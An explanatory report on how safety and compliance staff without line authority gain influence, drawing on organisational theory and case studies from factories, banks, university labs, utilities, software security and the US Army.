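# How safety and compliance staff gain influence in companies that give them low priority

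## Why safety and compliance functions are often weak

Many companies employ people to prevent harm, such as engineers who check the safety of aircraft designs, inspectors who test drugs, officers who monitor a bank's potential losses, and specialists who look for security flaws in software. These people bring in no revenue, and in most companies they cannot give orders to those who do. AI developers now have teams that look for severe risks in their models, and these teams are in much the same situation. Safety and compliance staff vary widely in how much they influence their companies, even within one industry, but they usually start from a weak position.

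### Line and staff

Line managers, such as the head of a factory or a trading desk, are responsible for making or selling what earns the company its revenue. Staff functions advise, check or support line managers but cannot give them orders. Most safety and compliance departments are staff functions, as are legal and accounting. A head of safety may be more senior and better paid than a factory manager and still have no right to tell that manager to stop a machine.

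The Safety and Health Innovation Network's *Role of Occupational Health and Safety (OHS) Professionals* (2026), a review of research on workplace-safety staff, uses the management researcher Daudigeos's definition of staff professionals. They solve an organisation's problems with their professional knowledge but stand outside its hierarchy, and so "lack the legitimacy of rank". According to the review, managers regularly ask safety staff about technical details but rarely about larger choices, such as which machinery to buy. In a French survey that Garrigou and Peissel-Cottenaz published in 2008, 44% of safety staff had no place in management committee meetings, and only 2.5% felt at ease negotiating with management.

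Safety staff often defend the arrangement that leaves them weak, in which line managers are responsible for safety. When their international network wrote a framework for the profession, its drafters deliberately avoided the title "safety manager" because they did not want line managers to think they could hand over that responsibility. That seems right, since the person who runs the machine is the one who can run it safely, but it leaves the adviser in an awkward position. A 2018 study by Provan and colleagues, as described by the Safety and Health Innovation Network, found that some safety professionals in the Australian energy sector insisted that safety belonged to line managers but also felt bound to set the limits themselves.

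In companies that give them low priority, safety and compliance departments do badly in contests over money, mainly because their success is harder to show than a sales team's and not because of anyone's character. A safety team succeeds when an accident doesn't happen, and the company can see little of that.

Suppose a control costs $1 million a year and halves the yearly chance of a $200 million loss, from 2% to 1%. On average it saves $2 million a year, twice what it costs. If a manager scraps it, the chance of ten years without the loss falls from about 90% (0.99¹⁰) to about 82% (0.98¹⁰). So the manager will probably save $10 million over the decade without suffering the loss. A manager who moves on after three years has a 94% chance of leaving before the loss occurs.

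The same arithmetic gives line managers good reason to doubt that a control works. They would also expect ten years without an incident if the control were useless, and companies do have useless controls. As with money, a 1% risk gets less attention than a launch, because the launch has a date and a customer waiting for it.

### Four professions

Aviation safety engineers work out what happens to an aircraft when a part fails or a pilot makes a mistake, and they check the design against the airworthiness rules. They usually report to the manufacturer's engineering managers. A new type of airliner cannot enter service without a regulator's certificate, and in the United States the Federal Aviation Administration lets some company employees do part of the checking on its behalf. Employees with this delegated authority can refuse to find that a design complies. A safety engineer without it can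 object, but the managers decide.

At a drug manufacturer, the quality unit checks raw materials, production records and finished batches. It usually reports to a head of quality rather than to production. US rules require the unit to approve or reject each batch before release, which gives it the clearest stop authority of the four professions. Stop authority is the recognised power to halt a release, shipment, trade or launch.

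Bank risk officers estimate how much the bank could lose on its loans and trades, and check each desk's positions against the bank's limits. The chief risk officer (CRO), who leads them, usually reports to the chief executive and often also to a board committee. Regulators in the United States and the European Union require large banks to keep a risk function independent of the business. Whether a risk officer can refuse a particular trade depends mostly on the bank's own limits and committees. In practice, it also depends on the officer's standing with the traders, which comes partly from pay and rank.

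Information-security teams look for weaknesses in a company's systems, watch for intruders and set the rules for access to data. The executive in charge is the chief information security officer (CISO), who often reports to the head of IT. Laws in many places require companies to protect personal data and report breaches, and New York's financial regulator requires the firms it supervises to appoint a CISO. These requirements apply to the company and seldom give the security team the right to hold back a product.

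### The three lines

Banks and many other large companies use a scheme from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) to describe how work is divided between safety and compliance staff and the business. Zack's *New Three Lines Model a Big Improvement* sets out the 2013 version. The first line is operational management, which owns and manages the risks. The second line is the risk management and compliance functions, and the third is internal audit. In a bank, a lending desk makes a loan and is responsible for it, the risk department sets the limit and monitors whether the desk keeps to it, and the auditors later test whether the risk department did its job.

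In July 2020 the IIA (2020) updated the scheme, dropping the word "defense" from its name and making the lines less distinct. Risk and compliance now appear as roles in both the first and second lines, and the Chartered IIA's *New lines*, an explainer on the change, puts support functions such as IT in the first line, next to the people who serve customers. Zack considers the new model an improvement because it reflects how blurry the lines can be. It may be more accurate, but it also means that a security team inside the IT department can be in the same line as the people it checks, under the same boss.

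Both versions define duties without determining who wins when a second-line officer and a line manager disagree. Explaining that requires a theory of power inside companies.

### Where a department's power comes from

The best-known candidate dates from 1971. Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971), in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, turned away from bosses and their subordinates and asked instead why some departments have more say than others. They looked for the answer in the division of labour. Hickson, in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, a short memoir of the project from 1989, gives three conditions:

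- The department copes with uncertainty. It deals with something unpredictable so that others can get on with their work.
- It is central, which means that other departments depend on what it does.
- Nobody else can easily take its place.

A department that meets all three conditions controls what the theory calls strategic contingencies, the things other people's work depends on. To gain power, a department must manage uncertainty, not just face it. A brewery's marketing department, for example, may face large swings in orders, but it gains power over production only if it evens them out.

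The idea grew out of a textbook footnote, where Hickson had read that Michel Crozier, a French sociologist, was about to publish a book suggesting that power goes to those who control areas of uncertainty. Crozier's main example came from the shop floor of a state-owned tobacco company, which he called the Industrial Monopoly.

*Les ateliers du Monopole Industriel*, a French teaching case on Crozier's fieldwork, describes workshops in which 60 to 120 production workers, most of them women, worked under a foreman. Each workshop also had about a dozen maintenance workers, who answered to a technical engineer elsewhere in the factory. Rules covered nearly everything. Output norms fixed the pace, and workers were assigned to posts by seniority.

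No rule could determine when a machine would break down. If a stoppage lasted under an hour and a half, the workers on that machine had to make up the lost production. If it lasted longer, they went to an annex to do duller work for less pay, or moved to other machines by seniority. The speed of the repair therefore mattered a good deal to them, and it depended on one man, because each maintenance worker had sole charge of three machines.

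The maintenance workers met all three of Hickson's conditions. They coped with the one large uncertainty left in the workshop. When they were slow, production stopped and other people's pay suffered. Nobody could replace them, because they had passed difficult trade tests and the company allowed no movement between job categories.

Maintenance workers regarded the production workers as their subordinates and often interfered in their work. In the survey, only 33% of production workers agreed that the maintenance men did what they could to repair machines quickly. Yet 84% said they got on well with their own maintenance man, while 52% thought their colleagues did, which is roughly what one would expect if they felt unable to risk a quarrel with him. When the researchers asked the foremen, who had the formal authority, whether the maintenance workers got in the way of it, 17% said yes, and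 the rest gave evasive answers or none. Crozier's *The Bureaucratic System of Organization* describes the foremen as barely involved in their work and rarely holding strong opinions about it.

The maintenance workers also held the leading posts in the two unions, to which 75% of the production workers paid dues. Some of their power may have come from the unions, but the case does not show how much.

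A security team that only sends advisory reports fails on all three counts, even if everything it reports is correct. Before each launch, it reviews the product and emails the product manager a list of 40 weaknesses, ranked by severity. This identifies uncertainty but removes none, so the manager has 40 more things to worry about. The product ships on the same day whether or not anyone reads the report. An outside consultant or a scanning program could write much of the list. One way to test such a team's position is to ask what would happen if it stopped work for a month. No launch would slip, whereas the machines in the tobacco factory would have stood still.

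A second, equally important difference is that a workshop breakdown caused trouble the same afternoon, while the breach a security team works to prevent may come once in ten years, or never. Line managers therefore do not feel the uncertainty the team deals with. Crozier argued that a rigid organisation resists change until something has gone seriously wrong, then changes in a short crisis during which personal authority can override the rules. If he is right, a safety team can expect its best chance to gain influence just after a serious safety failure.

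In Crozier's account, experts keep their independence only as long as nobody can reduce their task to rules. This implies that safety staff can weaken their own position by doing their job well. For example, a safety engineer who writes a clear checklist that any designer can follow makes the aircraft safer, but also makes the company less dependent on the safety department.

Hickson and his co-workers tested the theory in small breweries and packaging factories, chosen because each had the same simple set of departments, and by his own account the results were clear. Later support is more mixed. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory of Power*, questioned 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version. Astley and Zajac (1990), in *Beyond Dyadic Exchange*, found that a department's power comes from its place in the whole organisation's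 workflow, not from the balance of favours and needs between two departments. If they are right, a safety team needs a place in the workflow that the company's products actually go through, and cannot get far by making itself useful to one friendly department.

### Offices for outsiders to see

A company may set up a safety office without wanting the work done. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described organisations that adopt the structures outsiders expect of them and then carry on working as before, which is called decoupling. A regulator or a customer can easily find out whether a company has a safety office, but it is much harder to tell whether anyone acts on its recommendations.

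Danish history suggests that some of the demand for safety staff comes from outside companies. *Professionals without a profession* (Madsen, Hasle and Limborg, 2019) traces this demand to a 1975 law that created a need for experts by requiring employers to keep their workplaces safe by the standards of the day. The state also made companies in selected high-risk industries join an advisory service. In 2003 a new government decided to end compulsory membership, and the advisers then had to compete in a shrinking market. Evidently some companies had been paying for advice because they had to. But other firms wanted the advisers, since the largest group of those who moved elsewhere went to work inside big Danish companies.

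Decoupling can happen without bad faith. The Safety and Health Innovation Network describes a study by van Wassenhove and colleagues in which regulation made managers keener to demonstrate compliance. The managers passed that expectation on, and safety staff ended up producing proof of compliance, which protected the company from prosecution. Rae and Provan distinguish "safety work", which is any activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, from "the safety of work", which is the prevention of injury. A department can do a lot of safety work with little effect on injuries, and many of the Australian safety professionals Provan interviewed feared that their paperwork drew attention away from hazards.

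A safety or compliance office that began as a gesture can still become effective. Hale and Booth, two historians of the British safety profession, observe that the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 gave safety staff a "legal hook on which to hang their advisory role". Who fills the posts also seems to matter. Madsen and colleagues cite Lounsbury's research on new recycling departments, where the practices that took hold depended heavily on whether the organisation had hired people from the recycling movement or had given the task to its existing technical and janitorial staff.

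### What counts as influence

If an office can exist for show, its size is a poor measure of what it achieves. In this report, a safety or compliance office has influence when a line manager does something that he or she would not have done without it. This is close to the idea of power that Crozier took from the political scientist Robert Dahl. *Michel Crozier* (Musselin, 2024) describes power as passing between people in a relationship, where one person has power over another if she can get him to behave as she wishes.

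By this standard, a junior engineer whose question leads a designer to add a second sensor has some influence. Headcount, title and access may each help to produce influence but do not count as influence themselves, so a safety chief with 200 staff and a seat at every executive meeting has none if every launch goes ahead as planned.

The definition has two awkward consequences. First, nobody can observe the decision a manager would otherwise have made. Records sometimes help, as when a plan from March has no second sensor and a plan from May, after the safety review, has one. Often there is no record, because the designer expected the objection and never proposed the single-sensor version. That is also influence, perhaps the most valuable kind. Second, a changed decision can be a worse one. A quality unit that holds back a sound batch has influenced the company, and patients may go without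 the drug.

### The limits of the evidence

Most of what outsiders know about safety staff comes from disasters. When an aircraft crashes or a bank collapses, investigators can demand emails, question witnesses under oath and publish hundreds of pages. Nobody opens an inquiry into a crash that a safety engineer prevented. The public record is therefore full of warnings that managers ignored, but it leaves out the ones they heeded and the ones they ignored without harm. It can't show that managers ignore nearly all warnings, and it is better evidence of how safety staff's methods fail than of how often they fail.

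Field studies avoid this bias, but they cover few organisations. Crozier studied three factories near Paris intensively and surveyed two-thirds of the same monopoly's other factories more quickly. Daudigeos observed safety staff in one large construction company. Hickson and his colleagues tested their theory in breweries and packaging factories, so applying it to a bank's risk department or a software firm's security team extends it well beyond those settings.

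Larger studies tend to ask for opinions. Madigan and colleagues asked Australian managers and safety professionals which ways of persuading managers worked best. The answers are informative but do not show whether any decision changed. Studies that compare accidents are rare. The Safety and Health Innovation Network mentions one, by Hinze in 2002, which found that American building projects had more accidents on average when the safety officer reported to the site manager than when the officer reported to someone senior outside the site. The reporting line may explain the difference, or companies whose safety officers report to head office may take more care over everything else.

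## Tools and routine work that other departments come to depend on

Safety and compliance staff who cannot give orders can still get other departments to depend on them. They can build a tool that line managers use in their own decisions, or take over routine work that nobody else wants. Neither method requires a large budget or the authority to stop work. The evidence for both is better than usual in this field, because researchers have found pairs of groups with similar formal standing but very different influence.

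### Two risk groups in British banks

*How do risk managers become influential?* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2015) followed risk managers at two UK-based banks for five years. Earlier accounts explained experts' influence mainly by reporting lines and personal connections. The study added another explanation, toolmaking, which means building and adapting reports, models and procedures that bring an expert's judgement into other people's decisions.

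*How experts gain influence* (Mikes, Hall and Millo, 2013), a magazine version of the study, calls the banks Saxon and Anglo. The two risk groups had the same influence in theory, but in practice Saxon's group took part in critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside its own specialist areas.

Saxon's two main tools, both common, were a quarterly risk report and scenario planning, in which managers work out how the bank would fare under several different futures. The meetings attached to them may have mattered more. Kaplan and Mikes (2016), in *Risk Management*, list face-to-face quarterly reviews at Saxon and "star chambers" with the chief executive, where individual managers had to answer for what they would do next. Managers find it harder to ignore a report when the chief executive has read it and asks them about it.

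Saxon's chief risk officer told the researchers that the risk function had once been "so independent as to be totally irrelevant", and that its staff wrote histories and criticisms after the event. The bank later placed experienced risk managers inside the business to advise on decisions as they came up, and kept a separate central group for independent oversight.

Mikes, Hall and Millo think four competencies explain the difference between the banks. Trailblazing is finding new problems to which the group can apply its expertise. Toolmaking, as Kingbridge Centre's *Gaining Influence* summarizes it, is developing tools that embody and spread that expertise. Teamwork is involving a tool's future users in its design. *Do they look to you?* (2013), another summary of the article, reports that one risk group gave divisional managers early versions of its scenario templates, so that the managers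 could discuss them with their senior staff and later see their own changes in the final version. Translation is making the results clear to people who could not have produced them.

Saxon's risk managers were strong in all four, while Anglo's were strong in only some. Saxon's group also took managers' suggestions while keeping control of how its tools worked. This must have been difficult, since managers who wrote a template entirely for themselves might leave out any awkward questions.

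Two banks are too few to show which of the competencies mattered. The group's influence may also have come first, because managers are more likely to comment on a draft from a group the chief executive already listens to. The study is about influence, so it can't show whether Saxon lost less money.

The toymaker that Mikes (2014) calls Magic Toys, in *The Triumph of the Humble Chief Risk Officer*, is a slightly better test of teamwork, because the same staff tried the same tool twice. In 2009 its risk team asked senior managers to discuss four ready-made scenarios drawn from the World Economic Forum. The CRO said the resulting report ended up in everybody's bottom drawer because nobody could relate to the scenarios. He then let managers build scenarios from their own worries, and added a final hour in which they had to agree who would do what by when. By 2013 the company had held 23 of these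 sessions, which affected 21 business plans. The CRO thought the extra hour was the turning point, but he had changed the scenarios at the same time, so the effect of the hour alone is unclear.

### How chores became authority

Risk reports go to people who at least want to know how the business is doing, but much safety work means telling people to do things they would rather not do. Even formal authority (power written into a law, a job description or a company rule) may achieve little in such work. In *To Hive or to Hold?*, Huising (2015) studied relational authority, which is people's willingness to follow someone's instructions because of how that person has dealt with them.

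She shadowed two groups of safety specialists at a large American research university five days a week for four months, then several days a month for 22 months. The health physicists oversaw radioactive materials, and the biosafety officers oversaw viruses, toxins and other biological materials. 71 laboratories dealt with both groups. Both had a legal mandate and similar qualifications, and both handled the licences laboratories needed to use these materials.

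The biosafety officers kept the expert work (advice, training and an annual inspection) and left waste collection, supplies and spills to contractors, the facilities department and the laboratories. The health physicists did all of this work themselves, including delivering supplies, taking away waste, calibrating Geiger counters, and wiping floors and sinks to test for contamination.

For decades this made no visible difference. Then the US Environmental Protection Agency inspected the university, which agreed to set up a formal compliance system. New managers wanted to move routine oversight from the specialists to the academic departments, so they needed the specialists to write down what they knew. Both groups made a show of cooperating but wrote nothing down. The managers made progress only where researchers complained.

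Huising counted 13 complaints about the biosafety officers' practices and seven about the health physicists'. The health physicists settled all seven inside the laboratories. The biosafety officers settled two, and the other 11 reached the managers, who made the officers write standard procedures and then passed much of the officers' oversight to the departments. The managers also moved the disposal of biological needles and broken glass from the biosafety officers to the health physicists, who asked for and got more staff and money in return.

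The chores gave the health physicists a reason to be in each laboratory two or three times a month, usually unannounced, whereas the biosafety officers came once a year by arrangement. On these frequent visits, the health physicists learned things that no document contained. One with 40 years' experience looked for laboratories where people seemed tense and visited them more often, because tension often meant that people were close to publishing and likely to make mistakes. The biosafety officers read the scientific journals carefully, but when a student asked one of them where to put a needle contaminated with both blood and radioisotopes, she gave the wrong answer.

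Safety staff who knew the work could also offer help that people wanted. At one meeting, a biology department spent 70 minutes learning that it would have to hire outside technicians to move its chemical and biological materials to new laboratories. A health physicist then took about five minutes to explain that his team would survey, pack and move all the radioactive materials, provided that the laboratories stopped using them two days beforehand. A faculty member thanked him afterwards and came to support his work. The biosafety officers could have offered similar help but rarely did. In another meeting, one of them spent 90 minutes explaining the requirements for a new institute, and the laboratory manager left with a list of 19 things to do himself.

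When researchers broke a rule, the health physicists usually corrected them on the spot. One found a contaminated needle in an ordinary waste bag, listened to a long complaint about the training, had the researchers move the needles to the right container, and arranged for the laboratory to be retrained within a week. Managers never heard about the incident. The biosafety officers reported similar mistakes in their annual inspection findings, which angered researchers who had not understood the disposal rules.

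The health physicists and the biosafety officers both required researchers to keep laboratory doors shut. Researchers hated this because they went in and out all day with their hands full. The health physicists listened to their complaints and sympathised, but still told them to shut the doors and came back the next day to check. Their sympathy was credible because they struggled through the same doors with their own carts. Complaints about the biosafety officers' rule went to the departments' new compliance coordinators, who asked which regulation required it. None did, because the officers had made the rule on their own professional judgement. The university dropped the officers' rule and replaced the signs.

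Universities differ from companies in who holds power. Professors have far more control over their laboratories than most product managers have over their work, and a company's chief executive can close the safety team or order a department to cooperate. Huising warns that her findings may not hold where the experts have the same status as the people they check, or where other technicians already do the menial work. But bank traders and software engineers often outrank the people who check them, in pay if not in title, so the difference in status may carry over to companies.

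The health physicists also had a power that many corporate safety teams lack. Laboratories could not get their supplies without them, or use radioactive materials without the licence they handled. By the standards of Hickson's theory, they already had a place in the workflow. The study therefore shows that formal authority was not enough for the biosafety officers, but it doesn't show that the health physicists could have gained influence through chores alone.

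It also does not show that the health physicists made anyone safer. Before the reorganisation, the two approaches had produced no difference in recorded accidents or failures. One drawback of the private corrections is that they left no record. If ten laboratories make the same mistake and a friendly specialist quietly fixes it in each, nobody at the university can see that the training is bad. The government inspectors had a similar worry, because although they found no major violations, nobody could tell them how the laboratories stayed within the rules or whether others could do the same.

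### Measuring risk or joining the discussion

The health physicists gained influence by moving closer to the people they checked. Some bank risk groups have done the opposite, building measurements that few outsiders can challenge. Mikes (2011), in *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, compares the two approaches using detailed studies of two banks and 53 interviews at five others. She attributes the difference to each bank's "calculative culture", roughly how far its risk staff trust numbers.

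The risk staff at the bank Mikes calls Fraser Bank were enthusiastic about measurement. Groups like this measure separate kinds of risk, such as bad loans and falling markets, and then combine the measurements into one figure. That figure is often economic capital, the loss that a business should exceed only rarely, for instance in one year out of a hundred.

The combined figure gives the risk group some control over how the bank judges other departments. Suppose a lending desk earns £12 million a year and a trading desk earns £10 million. If the risk group assigns £100 million of economic capital to lending and £50 million to trading, their returns are 12% and 20%, and trading looks like the better business. If the group raises the trading figure to £100 million, trading's return falls to 10% and lending looks better, so the head of the trading desk has good reason to listen to the risk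 group.

The risk staff at Goethebank were sceptics who measured individual risks but did not try to combine everything into one number. They used scenarios, experience and intuition for large uncertainties they could not measure. They also left the boundary between themselves and the business blurred, apparently on purpose, so that they could take part in business decisions.

Mikes finds drawbacks to both approaches. The enthusiasts were better at establishing a distinct and independent expert department, but had little to contribute on strategic questions that did not fit their models. The sceptics could join those discussions, but lacked the mystique of complicated mathematics. Her earlier article, *Chief risk officers at crunch time*, describes risk officers who wanted to be "business partners". Some meant having an expert voice in important decisions, while others meant building risk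 measures into performance assessments. An approach that suited one bank could suit another badly.

The Goethebank approach seems better suited to safety staff who worry about rare or new kinds of failure, because they seldom have the loss data required to calculate economic capital. But it leaves them more exposed when a finance director looks for savings, because a team that is good in meetings is harder to defend than one responsible for a number the bank's accounts depend on.

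### Hydro One's small risk team

Hydro One, an electricity utility in Ontario, connected discussions of this kind to money. Kaplan and Mikes describe its chief risk officer as an independent facilitator who arranged conversations about risk and made no formal decisions. Mikes discusses the case at greater length, calling the company Electroworks, though she gives its real name in her appendix.

In 1999 the company was preparing to list its shares, and the board wanted a company-wide system for managing risk. Four consulting firms worked on it. According to the later CRO, each charged about a quarter of a million dollars for a nice report, and then nothing happened. The head of internal audit then took the job on with a team of two. He kept it separate from his auditing, and at meetings he wore a baseball cap labeled with the job he was doing. Aabo, Fraser and Simkins (2005), in *The Rise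 and Evolution of the Chief Risk Officer*, report that the work began with a pilot at a single subsidiary.

The main tool was a half-day workshop. Beforehand, the team sent managers a list of 60 to 70 possible threats, asked them to pick the ten most critical, and cut the list to eight or ten. In the workshop, the managers voted anonymously on how bad each one would be, how likely it was, and how well existing controls dealt with it. Then they discussed their differences and voted again. Executives set the scales for their own fields, so the chief financial officer decided how large a loss rated a 4 on the financial scale. The team had planned 12 workshops a year, but managers liked them so much that the team ran 60 one year.

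The team then worked with the investment-planning department to bring risk into the annual budget. Engineers who wanted money for a project had to state its cost and the severity of the risk it would reduce. The company ranked the projects by a "bang for the buck" index, the reduction in risk per dollar. Suppose new transformers cost $2 million and take 12 points off a risk score, while clearing trees from power lines costs $5 million and takes off 20. The transformers rank first because they take off 6 points per million dollars and clearing the trees takes off 4, even though clearing the trees would remove more risk in total.

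Such an index depends heavily on what a point means. On Hydro One's financial scale, a 4 was a loss of $75 million to $150 million in a year's net income, a 3 was $25 million to $75 million, a 2 was $5 million to $25 million, and a 1 was anything less. If we take the middle of each band, moving from 4 to 3 reduces the loss by about $62 million, while moving from 2 to 1 reduces it by about $12 million. Counting each step as one point would treat them as equal and steer money towards small risks that are cheap to fix. Engineers who scored their own projects also had a reason to exaggerate the danger, so it mattered that the investment-planning department challenged their figures.

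By 2004 engineers and top managers were so used to the method that the company dissolved that department, which had helped build a tool that others could run without it. This was much as Crozier would have expected. The risk team survived, perhaps because it still had work that nobody had turned into a template, such as interviewing 30 to 40 senior executives twice a year. When the CRO retired in 2012, the company gave his job to the man who had run the workshops, but with a lower title, and he reported to the treasurer instead of the chief executive. Mikes found that the team kept its influence despite its lower rank.

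Kaplan and Mikes conclude that many companies may not need a larger risk department or a more senior CRO. Their sample is a reason for caution, because they chose organisations whose risk systems had lasted at least five years and had the active support of top management. This excluded small, modest teams that got nowhere. Hydro One's risk team also had the chief executive's authority behind it, so it needed little of its own. According to the new head of risk, when managers could not tell her how a plan might go wrong, she suggested that they see him before she decided.

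Others can also take over a tool like this. Hydro One later adopted investment-planning software from an outside vendor, Copperleaf. The vendor's own account, *Risk-based Asset Investment Planning & Optimization at Hydro One*, explains that the regulator had asked for long-term plans based on risk.

### The paved road in software security

Software companies sometimes build an expert's judgement into tools, where it is no longer visible to the people using them. Engineers at Netflix use the term "paved road" for a set of tools that central teams maintain and any team can use to build and run a service. A product team may use other tools, but must then do the work that the paved road would have saved it.

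Security staff can use the paved road to make the secure way of building something the easiest way. Suppose an engineer needs a new website for the company's accountants. On her own, she has to write a login page, store passwords, obtain an encryption certificate, remember to renew it, and answer a security questionnaire. With the paved road, she starts from a template that uses the company's existing login system and renews the certificate automatically. She finishes days earlier, and would choose the template even if she had no interest in security. Nobody has to enforce this method, unlike the security reviews that Microsoft made compulsory.

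The team that maintains the template is in a much stronger position than one that only sends advisory reports, because services would start to fail if the team stopped maintaining it for long enough. The team also has less persuading to do. If 300 services share one login system, the team can fix a flaw in all of them with a single repair, while an advisory team would have to persuade 300 owners to make the change. The shared system also carries a risk, since a single mistake in it affects all 300 services.

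There is little evidence on how well the paved road of supported tools prevents breaches. A security team can count how many services use it and how fast a repair reaches them, but not how many breaches it prevented. The teams that choose the supported tools may also be more careful and would have had fewer problems anyway. Nobody seems to have studied the paved road as Huising studied laboratories, by comparing two security groups that served the same engineers in different ways.

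Her findings also suggest a weakness. If the road works well, engineers may go for years without meeting anyone from security, and the security team learns little about what they are building or why some of them stop using it. If the team answered support questions itself instead of handing them to a help desk, it would get some of the contact that the health physicists got from collecting waste.

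### How useful teams and tools stop working

A helpful team can end up spending all its time on other departments' requests. Suppose five security engineers have 200 working hours a week and receive 30 requests a week that take five hours each. That leaves 50 hours for everything else, including dangers that nobody has asked about. Because the team is quick and pleasant, it gets 40 requests a week the next month, which fill all 200 hours. Everyone likes the team, but its work only helps products ship sooner and doesn't change the products themselves.

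The health physicists avoided this by attaching conditions to their favours. They offered to move the radioactive materials only if there were no experiments for two days, and the man who made the offer told the department there would be a problem otherwise. They were friendly about the doors but still insisted that people shut them. One way to check whether a team has kept this habit is to ask what it last persuaded a reluctant manager to do. A team with no recent example may be on the way to capture, in which a checking function gradually adopts the aims of the people it checks.

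Putting advice in writing can make the staff who give it less necessary. When the biosafety officers had to write down their procedures for setting up a laboratory, laboratory managers could largely do without them. Saxon's risk managers also put their expertise into documents, but they kept control of their design, so anyone who wanted next quarter's version still had to deal with them. Safety staff who keep their knowledge in their heads also protect their position, but the company loses that knowledge when they retire.

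People can also keep using a tool after they have stopped applying the judgement behind it. In the 1990s, the staff responsible for risk at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs unmanned missions for NASA, concentrated on quality-control checklists. Kaplan and Mikes recount that these staff overlooked the danger that some engineers were working in feet and pounds instead of metric units, and that the laboratory lost a Mars orbiter to that error in 1999.

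Statistical models fail in a similar way when conditions change. Many banks use value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small, specified share of days. If the figure is $50 million at the 99% level, losses should be larger than that on about one day in a hundred. If the days are independent, the chance of five such days in two weeks of trading is roughly one in 40 million, so a bank that has them should conclude that its model is wrong. In the financial crisis, when losses came far more often than its models predicted, Goldman Sachs stopped relying on value-at-risk and looked instead at what its holdings would sell for each day.

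Dropping the model required people who understood its assumptions and had enough standing to overrule it. A risk group will find that harder if its influence depends on the one number it would have to give up. At Fraser Bank, the risk group kept extending its measurements into new areas while critics inside and outside the bank repeatedly questioned its methods.

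## Allies among line managers

Safety staff can win over managers with tools and routine work that the managers find useful. But they also have to ask for things that make a manager's job harder, such as delaying a launch or excusing a worker from an important exercise. When they can't order the manager to agree, they need the manager as an ally. Some of the best evidence on how staff win such allies comes from the US Army, where the chain of command is clear.

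### Army commanders and mental health professionals

After Congress in 2007 funded research and treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder and brain injuries, the Army built an outpatient mental health clinic for every brigade. The clinics' professionals often recommended that a soldier stay away from field exercises or other duties. They had no authority over the soldier's commander, who decided whether to follow the recommendation.

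Commanders had reason to refuse. According to NNED, an American behavioural-health network, they usually had to keep at least 90% of their sub-units ready for deployment, and the Army regularly assessed them on this. A soldier on restricted duty could therefore count against his commander. The professionals, who cared most about the individual patient, saw commanders as "bullies", and commanders saw them as "Berkeley hippies".

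DiBenigno (2016), in *Warriors versus experts*, studied this conflict for 30 months in four brigades at one Army post. Each brigade had its own clinic. At two clinics, the professionals could see soldiers from any unit and rarely got to know a commander. At the other two, each professional looked after the soldiers of particular units and was the contact for those units' commanders, but still worked in the clinic among other professionals. DiBenigno calls this second arrangement "anchored personalization".

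MIT Sloan's *Can organizational change help the Army address PTSD?* reports that commanders followed the professionals' recommendations 90% of the time in brigades with assigned contacts and 18% of the time in brigades without them. Commanders and professionals in the brigades with assigned contacts also found better solutions together. One soldier who needed 24-hour observation had to sleep on a cot at his unit's front desk in a brigade without assigned contacts, while a soldier in the same position slept at a sergeant's house in a brigade with them. Another soldier went on a training exercise as part of his treatment, under closer supervision and in a less stressful role.

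The gap is very large, but it comes from only four brigades, and whoever set up the assignments may already have been better at handling commanders. The percentage could also rise if professionals stopped asking for anything a commander would refuse. The individual cases are evidence against that, since the soldier at the sergeant's house was still under observation all night.

DiBenigno told the Yale Daily News that the arrangement may be less efficient, because a professional who sees only soldiers from certain units cannot cover for a colleague or use a free hour to see someone else's patient.

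### Why help must come before the first conflict

Even at posts with assigned contacts, some professionals gained influence and others did not. In *Rapid Relationality*, DiBenigno (2020) traced the history of 56 pairs, each a commander and a mental health professional. She describes a three-phase process in which the professional uses a short early opportunity to build a relationship before a major conflict or a series of minor ones can spoil it.

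Winning a commander's trust quickly matters because nobody knows when the first conflict will come. Suppose each week brings a 10% chance of a serious disagreement over a soldier. A professional who needs four weeks to win the commander's trust has about a 66% chance of doing so before the first disagreement (0.9⁴). One who needs ten weeks has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰). A commander who already knows the professional as helpful is more likely to take an unwelcome recommendation as honest advice. If they first meet over the disagreement, he can judge the professional only by the stereotype.

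DiBenigno also found that personal characteristics such as gender left some professionals with fewer tactics, or with slower and more tiring ones. If a commander gets to know male colleagues through sport, for example, a female psychologist may have to win him over another way, which may take ten weeks instead of four. Their first conflict may then come before she has won him over, even though her advice is just as good. A company that judges its safety staff by how well they get on with managers could easily mistake her slower progress for a lack of ability.

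Lack of time was the other obstacle. Professionals whose heavy patient loads left them no time to talk to commanders largely failed to gain influence over them. DiBenigno recommends giving professionals time to introduce themselves, so that their first dealings with a commander are not about a conflict. Those hours look wasted by the usual measures of productivity, because the professional could have seen more patients.

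Most differences between companies and the Army make the task harder. Commanders and mental health professionals deal with each other over one soldier after another, whereas a product manager may hear from the safety team once a year, just before a launch. Their first contact is then also their first conflict, unless the safety team creates an earlier opportunity, for example by helping with the plans months before. A commander can also see the soldier who will suffer if he refuses, but a product manager doesn't know the people a software flaw might harm.

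### Powerful friends and changing arguments

Daudigeos (2013), in *In Their Profession's Service*, studied how safety managers in a multinational construction company got things done without formal authority. Safety researchers Rae and Provan, who discussed the study on their podcast, identify the company as Vinci, a French firm with 231 subsidiaries. Daudigeos spent 18 months on the study, starting with observation on building sites and 40 interviews in eight subsidiaries, followed by 18 more structured interviews across a deliberately varied sample.

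He found that the safety managers relied partly on visible relationships with powerful people. A site manager who has seen the regional director ask the safety manager for advice may assume that the director will support her, and so he listens the first time. The safety managers also cited organizations outside the company, such as regulators, trade associations and competitors that already did what they were proposing.

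The safety managers changed their arguments to suit the listener. They told one manager that a new method saved money, and another that it shortened the schedule or that a senior manager favoured it. If these arguments met resistance, the safety managers fell back on the risk of legal trouble. They also used existing procedures, such as audits, accident investigations and design reviews, to get their advice into decisions.

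Safety managers had little influence in businesses that were short of money, and found it hard to start anything new where there had been few accidents. They had more influence where the safety record was poor, which broadly fits Crozier's account of change through crisis.

Some of the tactics were close to dishonest. One safety manager wanted a site to replace a building material with a safer, more expensive one. A government report had found no information suggesting that the existing material was harmful. The safety manager told the site manager that there was a government report on the material's health effects and that they needed a healthier option, and the site manager replaced the material.

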